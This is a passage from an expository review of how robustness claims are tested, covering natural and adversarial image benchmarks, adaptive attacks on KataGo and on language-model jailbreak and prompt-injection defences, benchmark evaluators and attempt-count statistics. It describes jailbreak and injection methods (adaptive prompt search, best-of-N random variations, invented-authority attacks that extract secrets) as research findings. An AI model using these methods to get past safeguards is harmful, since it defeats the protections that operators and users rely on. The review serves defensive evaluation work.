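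new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. To illustrate how this could produce such a regular pattern, they gave each photograph a difficulty, normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. A network with skill k gets a photograph right with probability Φ(k − difficulty), so its accuracy on the whole set is

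Φ((k − m) / √(s² + 1)).

If m rises and nothing else changes, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every network. The actual falls are close to equal, at 0.36 for the best network and 0.31 for AlexNet.

The difficulty depended a lot on how the researchers used the workers' votes. They built three sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. In the main set, an average of 73% of workers had judged that an image belonged to its class, close to the 71% for the original test set. In a second set the average was 85%, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. In a third, made up of the most-picked images, the average was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Changing the voting rule moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks designed after AlexNet.

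Nobody chose any of these photographs to fool a network, so all three sets are natural by origin. A developer's claim of 83% accuracy "on natural photographs" is therefore not definite unless the developer also says how the photographs were chosen.

### Simulated noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, left the photographs in place and damaged them by computer. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. For each type c, they add up a network's error rates E over the five levels and divide by AlexNet's total:

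corruption error = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over severities s = 1 to 5.

The final score is the average over the 15 types, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7. Most of that improvement came from making fewer mistakes on clean photographs. Once Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted those mistakes, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

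*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average-case performance, with each corruption weighted by its frequency in the real world, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. The benchmark's score, however, weights all 15 corruption types equally, so blur from frosted glass counts as much as a change in daylight. Carmakers in Norway and Spain would need different weights. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that the 15 types also leave out rotations, sideways shifts and objects that block the view. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize a sign that is lying on the ground or has snow stuck to it.

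### Photographs kept because a model failed

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues looked for clear, unaltered photographs that networks misclassify. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and other sources, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear and hand-picked clear pictures of single objects.

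The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those. The finished test, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of them right, and DenseNet-121, a different design that played no part in the selection, got about 2%. Ordinary networks usually get at least 90% right on standard photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimated that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

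In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) had already used the phrase "natural adversarial" differently, for a misclassified photograph that an imperceptible change would correct. Nearly 73% of the training images that their face classifiers got wrong were of this kind. Under that definition, it doesn't matter how the image was found.

The photographs in ImageNet-A fall on different sides of the line depending on the criterion:

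- **Origin.** The person who photographed a dragonfly wasn't thinking about ResNet-50, but the researchers kept the picture because ResNet-50 failed on it. An attacker who browses the web for a picture that defeats a filter does the same thing. The same file is a natural input on iNaturalist and an adversarial one in the test.
- **Form.** The pictures are natural, since nobody edited them.
- **Probability.** They are uncommon, but the final count doesn't show how uncommon, because the researchers could have picked hundreds more dragonflies with more time. The filter gives a better indication. It kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs, including some that were unclear or wrongly labelled.

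An accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't measure how often a network would fail on photographs that users submit. A network could fail on nearly every dragonfly in the test and still recognise most dragonflies on iNaturalist. The score can refute a worst-case claim, such as a promise to recognise every clear photograph of a dragonfly. DenseNet-121's failures are also evidence that different networks share weaknesses.

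The difficulty of such a test depends on the model that did the filtering. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to random guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They cite a similar case in language, a filtered test of common sense called Swag. When it was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

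### Selecting wrong answers along with hard images

A correct prediction also counts as a failure when the image's label is wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to study images selected because models failed on them. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

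The reason is a matter of proportions. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that survive the selection, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

θ = πc / f.

Here π = 0.111, f = 0.038 and θ = 0.61, so c ≈ 0.21. About a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier identified correctly, which is what a researcher would want from such a selection.

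ImageNet-A seems to have mostly avoided this problem. When Guo applied a version of its automatic filter to ImageNet's own photographs, 24% of the images it kept had wrong labels. In the published test, a volunteer who saw no model's answers found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images they could judge, about the same as in ImageNet. The researchers selected the published images by hand, which may explain the difference. The 10% figure is a rough estimate because the volunteer could not judge another 60 images, so the true share of all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

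Some images are still hard to classify when their labels are right. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept 444 whose labels two separate relabellings had confirmed. A different group of 36 models got 56% of these wrong, compared with 78% before the label check, so most of the apparent weakness remained.

### Where newer models stand

*DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model that learns from unlabelled pictures. With a simple classifier trained on top, it improved on all the early results:

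| Test | Early result | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 82.9% correct (best network in 2019) | 88.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.2% correct (same network) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% correct (ResNet-50) | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 76.7 corruption error (ResNet-50) | 19.6 |

The model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which matches pictures to written descriptions, scored higher on ImageNet-A (92.6%) than on the original test (85.4%), though ImageNet-A has far fewer classes. It scored 80.2% on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-A, which researchers built to defeat networks, has become fairly easy. Both models still score five to seven points lower on ImageNetV2, which researchers built to be ordinary, than on the original test.

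Part of that remaining gap may come from the tests. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues cite a later analysis that put the original drop in accuracy below 3.6 points. When Volkov and colleagues used their corrected labels for ImageNet, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a specialised classifier, stayed at about 91%.

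### Does one kind of robustness predict another?

If robustness to simulated damage or to attacks carried over to new photographs, makers could save themselves the work of collecting them. Taori and colleagues tested this on 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They called a test natural if it used unmodified images and synthetic if someone had altered them. (Usage varies: Tocchetti and colleagues count noise of the kind found in ImageNet-C as natural.)

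They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost much more. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones, using models with no special training for robustness. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

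ρ = new accuracy − β(old accuracy).

Among models with special training or extra data, ρ on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. Its correlation with robustness to small adversarial changes was −0.05. Training on much more data helped most consistently, but even the best such model only reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and another model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

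There were exceptions. Models trained to resist small adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that used the worst of several near-identical video frames. But the training reduced their general accuracy, and on average they scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than the same networks without the training. One adversarially trained model gained 5.7 points on drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise found that a defence attackers had already broken made a network's answers more stable under ordinary small changes. So robustness to attacks can carry over to some natural inputs, but a maker has to test for it in each case.

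Scher and Trügler (2022) give a more general reason for caution in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. Adversarial robustness is usually measured as the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but for accidental changes, the relevant quantity is the probability that an error in the data will change the answer.

An insurer might use a classifier to accept or reject applicants. It knows each applicant's age exactly, but its income estimates have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anna's result would change if her age differed by 0.1 units or her income fell by 3. Ben's would change only if his income fell by 1. Measured by the distance to the nearest input that changes the result, Ben's result is ten times as robust as Anna's. But only income is subject to error, and an income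 error would change Anna's result with probability 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.1% and Ben's with probability 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%.

This doesn't contradict the link that Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and errors nearby. Their noise was equally strong in every direction, so distance to the boundary is a good indicator of the error rate when the boundary is nearly flat. Scher and Trügler's method instead needs a realistic description of the data errors in each application, and its probability estimate will be wrong if that description is wrong. The method makes this estimate by drawing many random data errors, which they consider practical only for data with few variables.

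### Language and mixed-media models

Testers can use the same designs for chatbots by taking a new sample of users' requests, adding typing errors or rewordings to old ones, or keeping the requests that a model handled badly. Taori and colleagues cite work on language models that found limited transfer between natural and artificial one-word substitutions, much like their own results for images.

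*AdaLoop* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points and completing jigsaws, using a standard set and an "out-of-distribution" set. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the first and 80.6% on the second, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. The models had not been trained on the puzzles, so the lower scores may partly mean that the second set was harder for everyone. Accuracy doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to robustness for such models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 visual corruptions that found only a weak correlation between the two.

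Deciding what counts as a failure is often harder with language. Guo gave six models 50,000 ordinary questions about pictures, each with answers from ten people. All six models failed on 13.4% of the questions. On 66% of those, fewer than half of the people had given the official answer, compared with 19% of the full set. Many of the apparent failures may therefore be disagreements about the answer. A test of whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests would have the same problem, because someone has to decide which requests are harmless.

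Questions designed to be difficult can have clearer answers than ordinary ones. AdVQA contains questions about pictures, and its builders kept each question because it fooled models. Only 10.5% of its official answers were disputed in this way, perhaps because the builders had removed questions that people judged invalid.

In long conversations, each new input includes the chatbot's earlier replies, and a different chatbot would have led the user to write something else. A tester who replays recorded conversations therefore gives a new model inputs that its own users might never have produced.

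### Old inputs and rare ones

A test set can contain only inputs that someone has already collected. ImageNet's photographs date from 2012 or earlier, and Recht and colleagues looked for new ones from the same period. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues left out classes such as "iPod" because the objects had changed too much. These choices make comparisons fairer, but they remove change over time, which a system in use has to handle.

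Random samples also contain few rare inputs. If a sign reader makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen signs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), and it might misread every fallen sign. The carmaker has to seek out fallen signs to measure how often the sign reader misreads them, and it needs separate evidence of how often cars encounter them.

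## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

A carmaker can prepare for fallen signs because it knows about them in advance, but an attacker can wait until the sign-reading system is finished and then look for the inputs it handles worst. Many tests of defences leave this step out. Researchers instead run attacks that worked on older systems against a new defence and report how few succeed.

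Gilmer and colleagues explain that such a test can mislead because an attack that does not depend on the defender's system defines a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A good result then supports only an average-case claim about that distribution, even though an attacker designed every input in it. An adaptive attack has no fixed distribution, because its inputs change when the defence changes.

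Suppose a spam filter can block only one of two tricks, misspelt words or text inside pictures. If the spammers have to choose first, the filter blocks the trick they chose and none of their messages get through. If the filter's designer has to choose first, the spammers use the other trick and all of them do. Write R(f, a) for the success rate of attack a against defence f. Then, in general,

max over a of [min over f of R(f, a)] ≤ min over f of [max over a of R(f, a)].

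An attacker or defender who moves second does at least as well as they would have done by moving first. With a fixed attack, the attacker moves first, so a failed attack is weak evidence for the defence, though a successful one is still good evidence against it.

### Image defences

Three papers cover the 18 image defences that had proved weaker than reported by 2018. One of them, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued that their defences resisted attackers with full knowledge of the system.

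Most attacks on image classifiers use the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image increases the classifier's loss fastest. The attacker takes many small steps in that direction. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. This stopped the standard search but did not remove the classifier's errors. Athalye and colleagues adapted their search to each defence and kept to its designers' limits on image changes. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Five of the seven ended with an accuracy of 5% or less.

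Adversarial training, the better known of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. It repeatedly computes new attacks against the network during training, so the network learns from an attacker who adapts to it.

Readers can sometimes spot a weak test from its results alone. Gilmer and colleagues describe *hardness inversion*, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. For example, an attacker with full knowledge of a system can always ignore that knowledge, so if this attacker succeeds less often than one without it, the search for attacks went wrong. Athalye and colleagues add that an attacker who may change an image without limit should succeed every time.

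Even a well-designed attack usually measures only average robustness over test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for the weakest cases instead. They picked training images that seemed easy to push into another class, gave them wrong labels, trained the defended network, and tested whether small changes to the images could restore the right answers. With adversarial training, a standard attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images, while the test on the planted images succeeded on 91.1% under the same limit. The two rates are hard to compare directly because the second attack pushes the network towards what the picture really shows. But the gap suggests that an acceptable average can hide a group of very fragile inputs.

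### Go programs

A Go program should be able to respond to any legal move, so its maker cannot dismiss a strange one as outside the threat model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source program that can play better than any human.

Their first attacker won over 99% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and over 50% when it searched enough to play at a near-superhuman level. Human amateurs could easily beat it. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules.

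Critics disputed whether these wins were fair. The researchers had used Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal set common in computer Go, which count all stones left on the board as alive. Human players normally agree to remove stones that cannot escape capture, and KataGo would have won if that had been done. The researchers replied that they had set KataGo to play under the same rules they used for scoring. The wins therefore refute the claim that KataGo is unbeatable under those rules, but they are little evidence of how it would do in the game as people play it.

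The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attack no longer worked. When they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by capturing large groups of stones, which counts under any scoring rules. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help.

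In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo. Some protected against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against a version trained on positions from the known attack, 81% against one put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one built on a different type of neural network. KataGo was still far stronger than people in ordinary games.

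### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face jailbreaks from their own users and *prompt injections* from third parties, who plant instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally used fixed prompts or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

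The new attacks all followed the same cycle: propose some prompts, score the system's responses, and use the most promising prompts to improve the next batch. In some versions a computer ran the cycle, using gradients, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search. In another, more than 500 people took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

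| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Rewording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Screening with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Checks that rely on hidden information | Data Sentinel, 100%; MELON, 95% |

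Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Giving the search full details of how MELON worked raised its success rate against that defence from 76% to 95%.

The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one with the procedure from its original paper, and the procedures differed. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They still see some practical value in screening models, which can block unsophisticated attackers.

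Resisting the automated attacks is also not enough to show that a defence is robust. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors succeeded in all of them. The human figure pools many people's efforts, so it is not a typical attacker's success rate, but one person's success is enough to refute a worst-case claim. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test cannot prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

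### Adaptive tests in 2026

An attack success rate that rises over several rounds could reflect either learning or the extra attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the two, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a scientific paper. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier responses, while the defender started afresh each round.

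Attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round, depending on the defender, and in 7.9% to 16.8% over 15 rounds. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could remember earlier rounds succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that memory succeeded in none of 36 with the same number of attempts. Attackers in those scenarios therefore seem to have succeeded mostly by learning from the defender's responses, rather than through repeated attempts alone.

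Jain and colleagues also replayed recordings of successful attacks. The recordings succeeded in 67% of trials against the model that had originally failed, but in only 12% against the other two. A developer who tested a new model on recorded attacks against an older one might conclude that the new model was much safer, even if a fresh attacker could defeat it just as often.

A total success rate can also hide opposite weaknesses in different models. In one follow-up, Opus gave away a protected secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3 of 60. When the attacker invented an authority to get a paper accepted, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. Adding a paragraph that told the defenders to trust the original task over later contradictions cut successful attacks across six scenarios from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. It stopped the invented-authority attacks in that test but had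 no effect on how often the secret leaked.

Checking a model's responses with ordinary program code has worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine arrangements for protecting secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was the code check, which inspected each response before the user saw it and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

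This kind of check suits a secret that a program can look for, such as a password. A check for dangerous advice would be harder to write, because the harm depends on meaning. Also, 15,000 failed attacks do not support the error bound that 15,000 random inputs would, because a better attacker might try something this one never did.

Some designers of new defences now state the limits of their own tests. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who don't know a defence exists, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks and cover only the first group, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about the third. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) instead uses an attacking model that revises each new prompt based on the previous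 reply.

### When hostile prompts look ordinary

Many defences assume that hostile prompts differ in form from ordinary ones, for example by containing improbable strings of characters or by placing the harmful part at the end. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this assumption by auditing six defences on six models that people can run on their own computers. For each defence, they wrote down the assumption it relied on and predicted what would happen if that assumption was false. They then tested five of the defences on 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them from public sources.

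Without a defence, an average of 13.3% of the jailbreaks succeeded. With a defence, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. One defence flags text with high *perplexity*, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It flagged nothing in 3,000 tests. Another defence deletes the end of a prompt in stages and checks what remains. Against it, 13.2% of the jailbreaks succeeded, whether it deleted 10% of the prompt or half.

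The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. SmoothLLM, which alters random characters, seemed to make Phi-4 more vulnerable, with successful jailbreaks rising from 24 to 38.

Pratap and colleagues attribute that rise to the defence, but the evidence for this is weak. Success also rose from 0% to 11% for one model protected by the deletion method, which can block a prompt but has no obvious way to make a model comply with one. Variation between runs or a difference in procedure may therefore explain changes of about this size.

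They tested the sixth defence, a monitor that watches whole conversations, on requests split over four turns. Attackers succeeded in 42% of these conversations, which isn't comparable with the single-prompt results. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the successful attacks and in 15% of the conversations where no attack succeeded, so its alarms didn't help identify the successful attacks.

None of these attackers adapted to the defences, so the low success rates against the more resistant models do not show that those models are safe. The audit still refutes the assumption about form, because doing so did not require a strong attacker. It also weakens the case for defining adversarial prompts by form, since most of these defences could not distinguish such prompts from ordinary requests.

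### What a benchmark score supports

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes a more limited claim. MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. Its benchmark uses 264 hazardous requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each system receives every request both in plain form and in versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques. The first release covers eight models with downloadable weights.

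The threat model allows the attacker one text prompt and no knowledge of the system's internals. It excludes attackers who revise their prompts over several turns, as well as images, systems that use tools, and changes to the model itself. MLCommons keeps the specific attacks secret so that developers cannot train their systems on them.

The main comparison is the *resilience gap*, the fall in the share of safe responses when the requests are transformed:

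88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. For violent crime, unsafe responses rose from 1.6% to 16.7%. The gap between transformed and plain requests averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the transformed requests. Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether those three detected the attacks, failed to interpret the prompts, or gave answers that the automated judge misclassified.

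The grade is based on the rate of unsafe responses, because a small gap alone is not a good result. A system that answers every request harmfully has a gap of zero, and so does one that never answers anything. "Very good" means an unsafe response rate no more than half that of a fixed reference system, and "excellent" means no more than 0.1%.

A "very good" grade under attack supports the claim that when testers transformed these 264 requests with the chosen techniques and submitted each version in a single exchange, the judge found unsafe responses at no more than half the reference rate. Someone with access to the prompts could repeat the test and refute this claim. A five-turn jailbreak would not refute it, but the claim gives no assurance that such a jailbreak would fail.

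The score also doesn't estimate how often real users will receive unsafe answers. A request qualified only if it drew unsafe responses from at least two of 12 systems in a preliminary test. The selection then favoured requests that most of those systems had handled safely, and reviewers picked the final set partly because those requests were easy to transform. The developers also used three models to tune the attacks to be as effective as possible. These choices make the test more sensitive to jailbreaks but less representative of ordinary use.

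### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

An attack's success rate depends on how researchers define success. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, others require a real attempt to help, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. When a test produces thousands of responses, researchers usually use an automated evaluator to judge them, and it can make mistakes.

When MLCommons compared its evaluator with human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If r is the true share of unsafe responses and these error rates applied to the whole benchmark, the measured share would be

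0.836r + 0.379(1 − r).

This is at least 37.9% for any value of r, but the benchmark measured only 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% for transformed ones. The evaluator must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's responses than on the human-labelled sample, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the scores as precise. They consider the evaluator stable enough to compare systems, but acknowledge that its errors may affect some systems more than others.

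The choice of evaluator affects the measured success rate more for some attacks than for others. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) reports success rates for the same attacks on one model under different evaluators. For one attack, the rate ranged from 11% to 91%, and was 56% with GPT-5 as the evaluator and 88% with GPT-4. For another, the rate was 50% or 51% under each of ten evaluators. A single margin of error for all attacks would therefore be misleading.

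*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human judgements on two sets of responses. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into parts and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but people judged 35% of the responses it labelled as successful jailbreaks to be unsuccessful.

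Mu's agreement figures also imply success rates. People found successful jailbreaks in 22% of the 330 responses in the second set. JADES would have reported about 23%, and JailbreakBench's evaluator about 26%. The totals are close because missed successes offset many of the false alarms. A very strong defence would leave few successes to miss, so little would offset the false alarms. If every attack had failed and the evaluators raised false alarms at the same rates, JADES would report a success rate of about 4% and JailbreakBench's evaluator about 12%. Two research teams using different evaluators could then report a threefold difference between defences that had both stopped every attack.

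## Repeated attempts and attacker effort as measures

Even with a perfect evaluator, an attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a robustness claim, a system's maker could state how many attempts, or how much effort, it takes to make the system fail, instead of sorting inputs into natural and adversarial ones.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed an early version of this idea. Engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails, and Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure security by how much effort an attacker spends before a breach. They put ordinary inputs and attacks in one input space, but found that the two need different measures. Accidental failures build up as people use a system, whereas a system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a deliberate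 breach. For deliberate breaches they therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which can include money, hours, skill and even the size of a bribe.

Predicting how often breaches will happen also requires knowing how much effort attackers will spend in a year. The distinction between natural and adversarial therefore still applies, but to how people choose inputs rather than to the inputs themselves.

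### The chance of at least one failure

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt makes the system fail with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The system gets through one attempt with probability 1 − p and through N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after a million. An attacker needs about 693,000 attempts for a 50% chance.

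The expected number of failures is Np. A service that answers a billion prompts a day should therefore expect

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 failures a day

with no attacker at all. The scale is realistic, since Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries daily. The same failure rate can thus be good protection against one person who loses their account after 1,000 tries and still produce a steady flow of failures among ordinary users.

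### When attempts are not alike

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Published tests of prompt injection show how wrong these assumptions can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) give figures for several attempt counts. The fourth column below applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

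| Model | Attempts | Success with one attempt | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 17.8% | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attack success in every row. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests differed. The Opus 4.6 figures, for example, are for a model operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts.

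One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If ten of 100 harmful requests succeed half the time and the other 90 never succeed, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%, and the formula predicts 99% after 100 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because more attempts don't help with the other 90. When p differs between requests, 1 − (1 − p)^N has to be calculated for each request and then averaged. The result is never higher than the value the formula gives for the average p.

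Attempts may also not be independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of different responses to each request by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that the attempts differed. Dependence can also help the attacker, as it did when Jain and colleagues let attackers remember earlier rounds.

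For the service with a billion prompts a day, dependence between failures doesn't change their expected number, but it can bunch them. Suppose every failure comes from a single fault, which causes a million failures on one day in 1,000 and none on the others. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is 0.1%, and a month of testing would probably find none.

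### Experiments with random variations

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grows over thousands of attempts. They sent each of 159 harmful requests to eight language models up to 10,000 times, with small random variations, stopping when the model gave a harmful answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would have meant over 99% after 1,000.

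The variations did not depend on the model's responses, and a careless typist could have produced many of them. The requests were harmful, but they got past the safeguards mostly through persistence. Such inputs would be hard to classify as natural or adversarial by their form, but the number of attempts describes the attack well.

Hughes and colleagues checked apparent successes by hand, but they counted incomplete answers as successes if they gave relevant information. When they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so one success in 10,000 attempts does not mean that the attacker has found a reliable method.

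They also found that the results roughly followed a *power law*:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, though they were consistently too low for models with high final rates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 samples they predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

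Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that any fixed power law holds. Under a fixed power law with exponent ν, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is proportional to N^(−ν), so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same number. Biroli found that ν grew from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. A tenfold increase in attempts would break about a fifth of the remaining requests at ν = 0.1 and 99% at ν = 2. A developer who fitted a fixed power law to a small test could therefore badly underestimate a persistent attacker.

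Biroli also explains why other researchers had seen the unbroken share start to fall exponentially after many attempts. A test has a limited number of requests, P, and eventually the hardest one accounts for nearly all of the expected unbroken share. If each attempt on that request succeeds with probability p, the expected share after N attempts is about (1 − p)^N / P. The exponential fall therefore comes from the limited size of the test set, and a larger set would delay it.

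Biroli's alternative assumes that the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across requests. When fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Feng and colleagues' model was off by a factor of 1.7 for one language model and about 2 for another.

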